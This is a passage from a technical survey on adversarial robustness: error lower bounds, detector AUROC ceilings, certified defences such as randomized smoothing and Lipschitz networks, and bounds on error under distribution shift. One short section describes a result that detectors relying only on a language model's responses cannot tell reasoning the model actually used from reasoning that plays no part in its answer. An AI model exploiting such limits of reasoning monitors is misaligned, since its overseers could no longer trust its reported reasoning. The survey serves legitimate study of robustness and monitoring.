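They also calculated lower bounds on the error for classes 3 and 7 in MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, using 2,000 training images from each class. An adversary who can move each image by a distance of up to β can make two images indistinguishable if they are at most 2β apart, by turning both into the image halfway between them. The adversarially trained networks had larger errors than the lower bounds, and the gap grew with β, most noticeably on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training stopped converging at Euclidean distances above 3.8 for MNIST, 4.8 for Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 for CIFAR-10. Yet the distance at which no classifier can beat chance was much larger for CIFAR-10 than for the other two datasets. When the adversary was instead limited in how much it could change each pixel, the classes were so well separated that the lower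 bounds were uninformative.

The error floor computed from 4,000 images is on average lower than the floor for the distribution that produced them, because the best classifier for a sample does at least as well on that sample as the best classifier for the whole distribution. This bias can be large in high dimension, where a few thousand images may contain hardly any close pairs even if the full distribution contains many. It may account for part of the gap between the floors and the error of trained networks. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) instead derives bounds from the geometry of each class's distribution, but that distribution must be known.

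### A ceiling on detection

Two classes can also overlap when no input has been altered. For a detector, the classes are the inputs it should flag (positives) and the inputs it should pass (negatives). A small total variation distance (TV) between their distributions is bad for the detector, whereas a small distance between training and test inputs is not.

A common measure of a detector that gives each input a score is the *AUROC*, the probability that a random positive outscores a random negative, counting ties as half. It equals the area under the curve that plots the detection rate (one minus the miss rate) against the false-alarm rate x as the threshold varies. Flagging an input is an event, and its probability can differ between positives and negatives by at most TV. The detection rate is therefore at most x + TV, and never more than 1. The area under this limit is

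∫₀^(1−TV) (x + TV) dx + TV = ½ + TV − TV²/2.

At TV = 0.1, the ceiling on AUROC is 0.595, barely above the 0.5 of a random score. A detector with a false-alarm rate of 5% catches at most 15% of positives. No ceiling based on TV alone can be lower, because the best detector reaches 0.595 when a tenth of positives are unlike any negative, a tenth of negatives are unlike any positive, and the rest have the same distribution.

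Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues proved this ceiling in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023), with language-model texts as the positives and human texts as the negatives. They argued that detection must become harder as models imitate human writing more closely. But the theorem does not give the value of TV, and here too samples can show that TV is large but not that it is small.

If TV is zero, the ceiling is exactly 0.5. *SIFT* (Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues, 2026) proves a result of this type for detectors that check whether a language model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. If genuine reasoning and reasoning that plays no part in the answer produce identical responses to interventions, a detector that uses only the model's responses cannot tell them apart. A detector with access to the model's internal states might still do so, because the ceiling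 depends on what the detector observes.

In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023), Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues replied to the argument about AI-written text by pointing out that several samples from one source are easier to classify than one. For example, if an event has probability 55% for positives and 45% for negatives, TV is at least 0.1. With 100 independent samples, the number of times the event occurs gives an AUROC of about 0.92. With 1,000 samples, flagging the source if the event occurs more than 500 times keeps both the miss rate and the false-alarm rate below 0.7%. In general, n samples allow both rates to be at most exp(−n × TV²/2).

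The two results are compatible, since the bound of 0.595 applies to classifying a single sample. Having many samples helps an operator judge an account that has posted 1,000 messages. It helps less with a single essay, whose sentences depend on each other, or with an opponent who opens a new account for every message.

### Rejecting altered inputs

A defender might try to detect and reject altered inputs instead of labelling them correctly. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, showed that detection is easier than correct labelling only by a factor of two in distance.

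Suppose a classifier f may reject inputs. Call an original input *safe* if f accepts it with the correct label and every input within distance ε of it is either rejected or given that same label. Tramèr uses f to construct a classifier that never rejects an altered version of a safe input. Given an input z, the new classifier searches within ε/2 of z for an input that f accepts and returns the label f gives that input.

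If the opponent moves a safe input x to a point z at most ε/2 away, the search always succeeds because x is within the search radius. Any input it finds is within ε/2 of z, and so within ε of x. Since f accepts that input and x is safe, the label is correct. The new classifier's robust error at ε/2 is therefore at most the share of original inputs that are not safe at ε.

This extends the lower bounds on error to classifiers that can reject inputs. In the example of two Gaussian classes, the minimum robust error at distance 1 was 10.4%, so at distance 2 at least 10.4% of original inputs must be unsafe for any classifier, even one that can reject.

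Turning a robust detector into a robust classifier can take an impractical amount of computation. For a CIFAR-10 photograph and changes of up to 4 brightness levels per colour value, a full search could involve 9^3072 candidates. A practical detector might therefore exist even if no practical classifier of similar robustness does. Tramèr used the reduction mainly to check published claims. The results reported for 11 of 13 detection defences would have implied a classifier, though an inefficient one, far more robust than any known at the time. Such a claim could be true, but it needs much stronger evidence than a failed attack.

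### When the opponent controls only the inputs to be flagged

An opponent often controls only one class. Thieves choose the fraudulent payments, for example, but cannot influence the honest ones. The false-alarm rate then depends only on the detector and the honest traffic, so a held-out test can bound it. The 0.6% upper limit from the earlier example with separate error rates holds whatever the thieves do, provided honest payments keep the same distribution.

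The same test gave an upper limit of 7.7% on the miss rate, but only for frauds like those in the sample. If the detector passes even one kind of fraudulent payment, thieves who discover it can use it every time, and the miss rate becomes 100%. To guarantee that it catches every possible thief, the detector would have to flag every payment that could be fraudulent. It could do this by flagging all payments, but then the false-alarm rate would be 100%.

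The argument behind the AUROC ceiling also gives a lower limit on misses:

miss rate ≥ 1 − TV − false-alarm rate.

If thieves can imitate honest payments to within a total variation distance of 0.1, a detector with a false-alarm rate of 0.6% misses at least 89.4% of frauds. Collecting more data on honest payments would make the estimate of the false-alarm rate more precise but would not reduce these misses.

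An upper bound on the miss rate therefore requires assuming some limit on the opponent. If no kind of fraud can grow to more than five times its share of all frauds when the sample was collected, the 7.7% can rise to at most 38.5%. If thieves can only alter frauds from the old distribution within known sets U(x), certificates can bound the robust miss rate. A cap on the share of payments that are fraudulent limits only the overall error, so the detector may still miss every fraud.

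## Certificates calculated for a finished classifier

The 8.5% limit on robust error in the running example relied on proofs that, for most held-out inputs, no member of U(x) changes the detector's answer. Each proof is called a certificate and applies to one input and one finished classifier. A certificate usually gives a radius within which every altered version of the input gets the same answer. The *certified accuracy* at radius r is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and that have a certified radius of at least r.

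### Voting under random noise

*Randomized smoothing*, in the form that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter introduced in 2019, works for any classifier f because it uses only f's answers. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every feature of x, does this many times, and returns the label that f gives most often. If f gives the winning label with probability p above one half, the vote has the same winner for every input within Euclidean distance

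r = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

of x. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the radius is 1.16.

For the proof, suppose an opponent moves x by a vector δ of length s. The noisy copies now follow a Gaussian centred on x + δ instead of x. Let A be the set of inputs to which f gives the winning label. A has probability p under the first Gaussian, and we need the lowest probability it could have under the second. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about hypothesis tests, the worst possible A consists of the points where the second density is smallest relative to the first. For two Gaussians with equal spread, this ratio rises steadily in the direction of δ, so the worst A is a half-space whose boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. Moving x towards the boundary by s leaves A with a probability of at least

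Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − s/σ),

which is above one half whenever s is below σΦ⁻¹(p). In the example, a move of length 1 leaves the winner with at least 63% of the votes.

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure, which uses a small batch of noisy copies to choose the label and a larger batch of n copies to count how often f returns it. The binomial method then gives a lower confidence limit on p, typically with a failure probability α of 0.1%. If the limit is one half or less, the procedure abstains. At σ = 0.5, the radius is 0.99 if f returns the label for 990 of 1,000 copies, and 1.14 if it does so for 99,000 of 100,000.

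The number of votes also caps the radius. Even if all n votes agree, the lower limit on p is only α^(1/n). At σ = 0.5 the largest possible radius is 0.91 with 200 votes, 1.60 with 10,000 and 1.91 with 100,000. More noise raises the cap but makes the inputs harder to recognise.

The theorem applies to the vote over all possible noise. A vote over a finite sample of noise may still give a wrong answer near the edge of the radius, where the winning class's true share can be barely above one half.

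Networks usually need training on noisy inputs before smoothing works. At σ = 0.5, Lin and colleagues found that a CIFAR-10 network trained without noise had a certified accuracy of 8.4% even at radius 0, compared with 63.4% with noise training. On ImageNet the figures were 0.4% and 56.5%. Certification with 100,000 votes took about 10 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and two minutes per ImageNet image.

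### Replacing the votes with an approximation

Lin and colleagues proposed a way to avoid the noise training and most of the computation. They approximate the network near x by a linear function, work out how noise would spread its scores, and summarise the resulting label probabilities with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over lists of probabilities. They then draw 100,000 samples from this distribution, which takes little computation, and put the lower limit from those samples into the radius formula. They report certified accuracies at radius 1 of 75.2% on CIFAR-10 and 46.5% on ImageNet without noise training. Certification took 0.7 and 10.8 seconds per photograph, respectively.

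There is good reason not to treat these figures as certified accuracies. The Neyman–Pearson argument requires a lower limit on the share of f's actual votes, but the samples give a limit on the share under the approximating distribution. The linear approximation is meant for small noise, but at σ = 0.5 the noise added to a CIFAR-10 photograph has a typical length of 28, half the largest possible distance between two photographs. Lin and colleagues prove a bound on part of the approximation error, but the bound contains an unspecified constant, and they don't subtract the bound from the radius.

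Their own results suggest that the approximation's error is large. For a network trained without noise, actual voting established a majority for the correct label on 8.4% of photographs, while the approximation predicted one on 85.4%. Sampling error cannot explain the difference, because each photograph received 100,000 votes. If both figures describe the same network, as the experimental setup implies, the approximation predicted a majority that the actual votes did not show on about three quarters of the photographs.

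### Limiting how fast the scores change

A certificate can avoid random sampling if the designer knows how fast the classifier's score can change. Suppose a detector flags an input when its score f(x) is positive, and the score changes by at most K per unit of distance. K is a *Lipschitz constant* of f. The score can't reach zero within a distance of |f(x)|/K, so a score of 0.6 with K = 2 gives a radius of 0.3. With more than two labels, the same calculation applies to the gap between the highest score and each of the others, and the certificate uses the smallest resulting radius.

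Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of a network's layers gives a valid K, but often a very loose one. If each of 32 layers can stretch distances by a factor of 1.2, the product is about 342. The whole network may stretch distances much less, because the directions one layer stretches most may not be the ones the next layer stretches most.

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, built a network from layers that never increase the distance between two inputs. It uses orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length, and absolute values, which never increase the distance between two numbers. It also shifts some features by one position to combine information from neighbouring parts of an image. The product of the layers' constants is therefore 1. Hu and colleagues proved that, with wrap-around edges, a convolution on a single channel preserves all distances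 only if it is a shift, possibly with the sign reversed. The design was efficient enough to train with one to two billion parameters, whereas most earlier networks of this kind had at most 32 million.

The following certified accuracies are for Euclidean distance, with brightness values between 0 and 1. The smoothing results, from Lin and colleagues, are for ordinary voting with noise training at σ = 0.5.

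| Images | Method | Radius 0 | Larger radii |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt, with synthetic training images | 92.7% | 81.7% at 0.14; 55.8% at 0.42 |
| CIFAR-10 | Smoothing | 63.4% | 58.4% at 0.12; 41.4% at 0.5; 21.8% at 1 |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt, with synthetic training images | 63.6% | 55.2% at 0.14; 28.3% at 0.42 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | LipNeXt | 45.5% | 35.0% at 0.14; 18.0% at 0.42 |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt, trained for radius 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% at 0.14 |
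| ImageNet | LipNeXt, trained for radius 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% at 1 |
| ImageNet | Smoothing | 56.5% | 55.4% at 0.12; 34.6% at 1 |

LipNeXt does better on CIFAR-10 and smoothing does better on ImageNet, though the comparison is rough because the networks, training data and radii differ. Hu and colleagues note that the computation required for smoothing has limited most of its tests to 1,000 images or fewer. On ImageNet at radius 1, the best earlier Lipschitz network in their comparison reached 14.2%. The progress was smaller at radius 0.14, where BRONet, a 2025 network by Lai and colleagues, had already reached 40.7% with synthetic training images.

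A Lipschitz certificate takes one pass through the network and has no failure probability. But it assumes exact arithmetic, so a careful implementation would subtract an allowance for rounding error from each certified radius.

### Tracking ranges through the layers

Another deterministic method starts from the range of values an opponent can give each feature and calculates the range each layer can produce. In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) describe two versions, *interval bound propagation* and *convex relaxation*.

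A small example shows how interval propagation and convex relaxation differ. Suppose a detector has two features, a between 0.5 and 0.7 and b between 0.2 and 0.4. Its first layer computes u = a + b and v = a − b, and it flags the input if u − v − 0.3 is positive. Interval propagation bounds u between 0.7 and 1.1 and v between 0.1 and 0.5, so it bounds the score between −0.1 and 0.7. This range includes negative values, so interval propagation gives no certificate. But u − v equals 2b, so the true score is at least 0.1 and the detector flags every input in these ranges. The interval bound is loose because it allows u and v to vary independently. Convex relaxation keeps the linear relations between features and would certify the input.

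Keeping track of them takes more computation and memory. Cullen and colleagues describe both versions as infeasible for complex networks or high-dimensional inputs. Designers can narrow the ranges by penalising wide ones during training, but this changes the classifier.

### From certified inputs to a probability

Suppose 7,000 of the 10,000 held-out inputs have both a correct label and a certificate that covers all of U(x). If the other 3,000 are counted as robust errors, as in the 8.5% example, the robust error under P is at most 30.8%, with 95% confidence. The same count on only the inputs that should be flagged bounds the robust miss rate. For example, 300 failures among 1,000 such inputs give an upper limit of 32.5%.

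With randomized smoothing, each certificate has a small chance of being wrong, but this hardly affects the bound. Let R be the robust error of the vote over all possible noise, and let q be the probability that a random input fails to receive both a correct label and a certificate. An input with a robust error can receive both only if the certificate is false, which has probability at most α, so q ≥ R(1 − α) and therefore R ≤ q/(1 − α). With α = 0.1%, the limit is still 30.8% after rounding. The argument requires fresh noise for each input, and settings such as σ must be fixed before anyone looks at the held-out data. Hu and colleagues consider a 0.1% failure rate unacceptable for critical security uses, an objection that is stronger for a particular input than for a bound on an average.

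The earlier bound for drift with limited average movement can also use certified radii in place of exact distances to an error. If the 7,000 certificates each have a radius of at least 1, and inputs move by 0.05 on average without changing their labels, the bound on ordinary error under Q is 35.8%.

If Q differs from P in some unknown way, the 7,000 certificates give no limit on R_Q. An operator can still calculate a certificate for each new input, because the calculation uses neither P nor the true label. If a received input z has a certified radius of at least r, and the opponent moved the original by no more than r, the original would have received the same label as z. But the classifier may have been wrong about the original too. The operator can also measure the share of new inputs that have certificates, but needs true labels to find how many of those inputs are classified correctly.

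### A network intrusion detector

Certificates are more useful when the perturbation set matches what the opponent controls. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (Hong, Kundu et al., 2025) extended smoothing to noise that varies between features. If feature i moves by δ_i and has noise scale σ_i, the certificate limits the length of the vector with entries δ_i/σ_i. With scales of 0.25 and 1 and p = 0.99, it covers a movement of 0.58 in the first feature or 2.33 in the second, but not both at once. The smallest scale sets the radius that holds in every direction, which is 0.58 here. The proof assumes that the scales stay the same when the input moves, so choosing scales separately for each input requires a further argument.

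*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Li, 2026) applied noise only to features that an attacker can set directly, such as packet counts and port numbers. The detectors were 8-billion-parameter language models that read a network connection's features as text and named the type of traffic. In the CIC-IDS-2018 dataset, which has four traffic types, the attacker controls 14 of 25 features. Li used 200 votes per connection and σ = 0.25, so no certified radius could exceed 0.456.

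At a Euclidean radius of 0.05, certified accuracy on this dataset was 76% for one model and 68% for the other. Without noise training, the figures were 21% and 14%, no better than guessing among four types. On a third dataset, RT-IoT2022, the same training procedure gave 4% and 10%. Doubling the number of noisy training copies raised these to 76% and 69%, but lowered the first model's result on CIC-IDS-2018 to 61%.

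Using the same kind of noise in training and certification mattered more than limiting the noise to the attacker's features. The first model was trained with noise on the attacker's features only, and certifying it with noise on every feature gave 4% instead of 76%. A version trained with noise on every feature reached 57%. On another dataset, HIKARI-2021, that version reached 99%, compared with 82% for Li's method.

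Li's threat model lets the attacker change each of the 14 features by up to 0.05, so an input can move a distance of up to 0.05 × √14 = 0.187. The first model's certified accuracy at that radius was 69.4%. The test contained 160 connections, 40 of each type, and the 49 that were not certified correct give an upper limit of about 37% on the robust error for an equal mix of the four types. Real traffic has a different mix. Confusing two kinds of attack also counts as an error here, although the detector would still have raised an alarm.

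The perturbation set leaves out some simple attacks. Li scales the on/off flags in packet headers to 0 and 1, so switching one flag moves the input by 1, more than twice the largest possible radius at σ = 0.25. At σ = 1 the largest possible radius is 1.83, but the first model's median certified radius on CIC-IDS-2018 was 0.96, so at most half of its certificates cover one switched flag. The certificates also assume that features an attacker affects indirectly, such as the overall flow rate, stay fixed, although they may change when the attacker sends different packets.

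### Whether certificates provide security

Cullen and colleagues argue that certified robustness does not yet imply security, and that users may trust the word "guarantee" too much. They don't dispute the theorems. Their main point is that a wrong answer can have a certificate. A classifier that gives every input the same label, with 75% of the noisy votes, has a certificate at every input and may be wrong most of the time. An attacker who can change an input enough can also move it so far into the region of another label that the altered version receives a certificate.

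This objection doesn't apply to the held-out count when the opponent is known, because the count includes only inputs certified with the correct label, and every alteration of such an input within the tested radius also receives that label. The count doesn't cover an opponent who can go beyond that radius, and it can't be used to tell whether a particular input has been altered.

The choice of distance is a harder problem. If an opponent changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 photograph equally, a Euclidean radius of 0.42, measured with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, allows a change of only about 2 levels out of 255 in each. The usual attack in the experiments with generated images could change each value by up to 8 levels, which corresponds to a Euclidean distance of up to 1.74. The LipNeXt results for radii up to 0.42 therefore don't bound the robust error under that attack. Euclidean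 certificates are also unlikely to cover rotations, and they don't cover tampering with the training data.

Cullen and colleagues add that an attacker who can see the certified radii learns where not to search for errors. They recommend showing the radii only to trusted users. An upper limit on robust error holds even if an attacker finds every error in U(x), so disclosing the radii can't invalidate it. Disclosure could still help an attacker find errors outside U(x), or the errors inside U(x) that the limit allows.

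At the speeds Lin and colleagues measured for ordinary smoothing, certifying 10,000 held-out photographs one at a time would take about 27 hours for CIFAR-10 and two weeks for ImageNet. That may be acceptable for a single test, and the votes can be split among many processors, but certifying every input the classifier receives in use is much harder. Fewer votes are sometimes enough. When Li increased the number from 200 to 1,000, certified accuracy at radius 0.05 rose by 1.2 percentage points on average and by at most 4.1. Lipschitz certificates avoid repeated voting but restrict the design of the network.

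Cullen and colleagues argue that partial protection may not be better than none, because a certificate may lead its users to neglect other defences. They support this claim about how people behave mainly by analogy with privacy guarantees. They also call for tests on data closer to real uses, and for shared, audited code, because small floating-point errors have made software for differential privacy, a method of protecting personal data, vulnerable to attack.

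### Choosing a perturbation set for text

For text, even defining the perturbation set is difficult. Gaussian noise can only be added to numbers, and there is nothing halfway between two words. Li avoided this problem by adding noise to the traffic measurements before converting them to text, but emails and questions to a chatbot aren't produced from such measurements.

*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies smoothing to models that answer questions about images. It adds noise to the image, keeps the text of the question fixed, and uses a second language model to judge whether each reply is harmful. If the judge has the same error probability e on harmful and harmless replies, and labels a share q of replies harmless, the true harmless share is (q − e)/(1 − 2e). When q is above one half and e is below one half, the true share is at least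 q, so the radius calculated from q remains valid even if e is unknown.

That conclusion depends on the judge having the same error rate on harmless and harmful replies. Suppose it labels every harmless reply correctly but misses 30% of the harmful ones. If it labels 90% of replies harmless, the true share is (0.9 − 0.3)/0.7, or 86%, so a radius calculated from the 90% is too large. The certificate also covers only the majority verdict over many noisy images, so an individual reply may still be harmful.

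Seferis and colleagues leave changes to characters and words for later work. They suggest adding noise to the *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a model. A radius in that space is hard to interpret, because most points within it don't correspond to any actual message, and a harmless synonym may lie outside it. Adding or removing a word also changes the number of embeddings.

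Another option is to list the permitted substitutes for each word. With four substitutes for each word of a 100-word message, there are about 10^70 versions, too many to test one by one. Interval propagation can cover them all with a range that contains the embeddings of every permitted word. The range also contains many points that represent no word, which makes the certificate harder to obtain. Someone must also ensure that every combination of substitutes preserves the true label.

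Cullen and colleagues mention certificates based on *edit distance*, the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one sequence into another. Edit distance can compare messages of different lengths, but it tracks meaning no better than a count of changed words. If a thief writes a new message from scratch, a certificate for an old message protects against the new one only if the two are close in edit distance.

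## Experiments on whether the bounds hold under real shifts

A bound calculated from unlabelled test inputs has to assume something about the missing labels, such as that the joint error λ is small. Researchers can test such an assumption on past labelled shifts by calculating the bound without the labels, then using them to check whether the error is below the bound. Rosenfeld and Garg did this in 2023 for a bound meant to be small enough to be useful.

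### Training a critic

Their method trains a second classifier c, the *critic*, to give the same labels as the classifier h on training inputs and different labels on test inputs. The *disagreement discrepancy* is the gap between the two rates of disagreement:

Δ(h, c) = Q(h ≠ c) − P(h ≠ c).

The critic represents a possible true rule under which h does well in training and badly on Q. If a thorough search finds only critics with small gaps, no simple rule that fits the training data would make h fail badly on Q.

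Suppose n_P labelled inputs from P and n_Q unlabelled inputs from Q remain after training both classifiers. With probability at least 1 − δ,

R_Q(h) ≤ (measured error on P) + (measured Δ(h, c)) + √( (n_P + 4n_Q) ln(1/δ) / (2 n_P n_Q) ),

provided that Δ(h, true rule) ≤ Δ(h, c). This condition means that the true labels are no worse for h than the critic's labels.

The square-root term allows for sampling error. Each training input contributes between −1/n_P and 1/n_P to the sum of the first two terms, because an error by h adds 1/n_P and a disagreement with the critic subtracts it. Each test input contributes 0 or 1/n_Q. The square-root term follows from these ranges by Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that a sum of independent bounded terms is far from its mean. With 10,000 inputs on each side and 99% confidence, the allowance is 3.4 percentage points. If the critic in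 the running example disagrees with the detector on 1% of training inputs and 6% of test inputs, the bound is 1% + 5% + 3.4% = 9.4%.

### An assumption equivalent to the bound

If one rule labels both training and test inputs, an error by h is simply a disagreement with that rule, so

R_Q(h) = R_P(h) + Δ(h, true rule).

The assumption about the critic is therefore true exactly when R_Q(h) ≤ R_P(h) + Δ(h, c), which is the bound without the sampling term, as Rosenfeld and Garg point out. The proof adds only the sampling term, so support for the rest of the bound depends on whether the assumption is plausible and how often it has held.

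Rosenfeld and Garg argue that the assumption is plausible because the critics are flexible and because, as noted earlier, nobody chose the true rule to make h fail. The critics are linear functions of the *features* that a trained network computes in its last hidden layer, or of its *logits*, the raw scores it gives each label. Rosenfeld and Garg cite experiments suggesting that linear functions of such features can often label shifted data well.

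The bound can fail when the critics are too simple, as the earlier threshold example shows. With thresholds as critics, the bound is 0.40 before sampling error. If the true rule flags only inputs between 0.3 and 1, the test error is 0.50, so the bound fails. With intervals as critics, the largest gap is 0.50 and the bound is 0.55, which holds.

### Estimates based on confidence

Most methods for judging a classifier on unlabelled test inputs give an estimate of its error rather than a limit. They use the network's *confidence*, the probability it gives to its chosen label. Rosenfeld and Garg compared their bound with four of them:

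- *Average confidence* takes the mean confidence on test inputs as the accuracy. A mean of 97% gives an estimated error of 3%.
- *Difference of confidences* adds the fall in mean confidence to the error measured on P. In the running example, a fall from 99% to 97% gives 1% + 2% = 3%.
- *Average thresholded confidence* (ATC) finds the confidence level below which the share of held-out training inputs equals the error on P. If 100 of the 10,000 held-out inputs and 400 of 10,000 test inputs fall below that level, the estimate is 4%.
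- *Confidence optimal transport* (COT) measures how far the network's lists of probabilities on test inputs lie from the true labels of held-out training inputs.

Networks tend to be overconfident, so users first *calibrate* the probabilities by adjusting them to match the accuracy on held-out data from P. A network calibrated on P may still assign high probabilities to wrong predictions on Q, and users cannot detect this from unlabelled inputs.

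Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, address the related problem of rare classes. A network trained on few examples of a class tends to be underconfident when it predicts that class and overconfident when it predicts a common one. A single correction can then match the overall accuracy but estimate the miss rate poorly. Their tool, MOVAL, fits a separate correction for each class and combines several confidence scores. They tested it on six tasks with 6,572 test settings and report that it reduced the estimation error by 43% on real-world classification tasks compared with the best earlier methods. But MOVAL also returns estimates without an upper limit, and a smaller average error doesn't show how often an estimate is too optimistic.

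### Results on eleven image datasets

Rosenfeld and Garg tested the methods on 11 image datasets. The test images included tissue slides from other hospitals, satellite pictures from later years, photographs for networks trained on computer renderings, and pictures blurred or covered with artificial frost. In four datasets, each class contained different subtypes in training and testing. For example, the class "dog" might include some breeds in training and others in testing.

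The table gives the share of shifts for which the true error was at most the predicted error, and the mean distance between the two in percentage points. It reports results separately for ordinary features and *domain-adversarial* ones, which training has made similar under P and Q.

| Method | Shifts bounded, ordinary features | Mean distance | Shifts bounded, domain-adversarial features | Mean distance |
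|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 12.2% | 10.6 | 1.7% | 10.8 |
| Difference of confidences | 16.7% | 10.5 | 1.7% | 10.9 |
| ATC | 30.0% | 6.7 | 18.3% | 8.4 |
| COT | 25.6% | 6.9 | 18.3% | 8.1 |
| Critic on full features | 100% | 28.1 | 100% | 19.2 |
| Critic on logits | 98.9% | 15.0 | 75.0% | 9.4 |
| Critic on logits, no sampling term | 75.6% | 8.3 | 41.7% | 6.4 |

With ordinary features, the best of the four estimators gave a valid upper bound on the error for only 30% of the shifts, whereas an estimator that was too high as often as too low would do so for about half. When the estimators underestimated the error, they did so by 8 to 12 percentage points on average. The underestimate grew with the true error, so the estimators were least reliable under the most harmful shifts.

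The critic's bounds were much safer but also much looser. With a true error of 20%, adding 15 points gives 35%, and adding 28 points gives 48%. Part of the looseness comes from small test sets. Some had only 68 images, for which the sampling term alone is at least 18 points.

Adding a fixed margin easily corrects some of the estimators' failures and achieves much of the critic's coverage. Rosenfeld and Garg chose the margin on ten datasets and tested it on the eleventh. With a target of 95% coverage, COT with the margin bounded 94.4% of shifts, and its bounds were on average 14.0 points from the true accuracy, slightly closer than those of the critic on logits. But on the shifts it missed, it overstated accuracy by 6.5 points on average, compared with 0.1 points for the critic.

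The 98.9% is partly a result of using logits, which Rosenfeld and Garg chose over full features after seeing that they gave smaller bounds that still held on these shifts. When they instead restricted the critic to fewer and fewer combinations of features, the bounds shrank and eventually failed on many shifts. They propose a warning score based on how quickly and steadily the critic learns to agree with h on training inputs, but it correlates only roughly with how far the bound lies above the true error.

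### How much a record of success supports

The percentages for ordinary features come from 90 combinations of a shift and a training method. If these were independent draws from all the shifts a user might meet, the binomial method would limit the failure rate, with 95% confidence, to 3.3% for full features (no failures) and 5.2% for logits (one failure). But they come from only 11 datasets, and results within a dataset resemble each other. If each dataset counts as one draw, the limit for full features rises to about 24%. Even this limit assumes that future shifts resemble those in public image collections, which may not be true for a fraud detector.

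Test labels can sometimes confirm the assumption for a particular past shift. They do so when the measured test error is so far below the sum of the training error and the critic's gap that chance can't plausibly explain the difference. Rosenfeld and Garg allowed a one-in-a-million chance of a false confirmation, which requires a margin of 7.4 percentage points with 10,000 inputs on each side. Among shifts with ordinary features and at least 500 test images, they confirmed the assumption for 55.7% with full features and 25.7% with logits. The assumption remains undecided for the other shifts. The confirmations are useful mainly as evidence about similar future shifts.

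### Features that hide the shift

Rosenfeld and Garg anticipated the fall to 75% for domain-adversarial features. A critic with a large gap can be used to distinguish training inputs from test inputs, since an input on which it disagrees with h probably came from Q. With equal numbers of each, this test is right with probability (1 + Δ)/2, or 70% for a gap of 0.4. Domain-adversarial training trains the features to make such tests fail, which forces the gap towards zero, but the true test error need not fall with it, as in Zhao and colleagues' example.

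The bound computed from full features still held for every shift in this group. When the logit-based bound failed, it overstated accuracy by 5.3 points on average, about half as much as the confidence-based estimators did. But the drop in coverage shows that a bound can become unreliable when training minimises the same quantity that the bound measures. Selecting among many networks by their disagreement discrepancy could cause a similar problem, even without domain-adversarial training.

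### Discounting disagreement where inputs overlap

Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, tried to tighten the bound. They observed that training and test inputs often overlap, and that the critic must then both agree and disagree with h on similar inputs. In simulations with 4,000 datasets of points in a plane, greater overlap made the original critics disagree with h even on training inputs. They trained another classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs, and gave less weight to disagreement on test inputs that looked like training inputs.

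This also assumes that h's errors within the overlap have no more total probability under Q than under P. The assumption can fail even if the labelling rule never changes, though it seems natural for a classifier that has seen many inputs of that kind. In the two-input example, the classifier was wrong on input *b*, which had probability 1% under P. If *b* has probability 20% under Q, both inputs can count as overlap, and the theorem gives a bound of 1% plus the sampling term, although the true error is 20%. The algorithm uses gradual weights instead of a sharp overlap. An ideal version would give *b* a weight of 95%, so training would still push the critic strongly to disagree there.

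On real data, mostly the same image collections plus a set of online comments, the new bounds were closer to the true error but failed more often. These are the results for ordinary features at 99% confidence:

| Critic | Shifts bounded | Mean distance |
|---|---|---|
| Original, full features | 100% | 28.4 |
| Overlap-aware, full features | 98.9% | 25.4 |
| Original, logits | 98.9% | 15.3 |
| Overlap-aware, logits | 93.4% | 11.9 |

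For logits, the overlap-aware bound failed on 6.6% of shifts, although under the theorem it should fail on at most 1%. Such an excess would be very unlikely in this many independent trials, so at least one of the assumptions probably fails on some of these shifts. Mishra and Liu suspect that the method sometimes overestimates the overlap. When the bound failed, it overstated accuracy by a fairly small amount, 2.9 points on average. That may be acceptable to someone who wants a good estimate, but someone who needs a limit would do better with the original critic.

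### Searching for a more damaging critic

The original critic may also find too little disagreement. Small changes to a network usually leave the number of disagreements unchanged, so training cannot maximise that number directly and uses a smooth loss instead. In *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) proved that the earlier losses can lead to the wrong critic when there are more than two labels, even with unlimited data and a critic that can represent any function.

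To maximise the discrepancy, a critic should disagree with h on every input that is more likely under Q than under P. But with ten labels, the critic that minimises Rosenfeld and Garg's loss still agrees with h on inputs up to 1.8 times as likely under Q as under P. The measured discrepancy is then too small, which makes the bound too small. The problem doesn't arise with two labels, so it doesn't affect the detector in the running example.

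Marchant and colleagues proposed a loss that penalises the critic on test inputs by −ln(1 − q), where q is the probability it gives to h's label. They state that this loss always leads to the right critic in the limit, but their proof wrongly assumes that q is above one half whenever the critic agrees with h. With ten labels and an input 1.5 times as likely under Q as under P, the combined loss is smallest at q = 40%, however the critic divides the other 60%. If it divides that 60% equally among the other nine labels, h's label is still the most probable, so the critic agrees with h where it should disagree. Counting the critic as disagreeing whenever q is below one half would fix this.

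The new loss nevertheless did better in practice. Across 130 combinations of shifts and networks from the same 11 datasets, it gave the larger discrepancy in almost 80% of them. Among networks with domain-adversarial features, the number of failed bounds fell from 13 to 6. But with either loss, the bounds failed more often than the theorem allows when δ was small. Rosenfeld and Garg had not found this excess for ordinary features.

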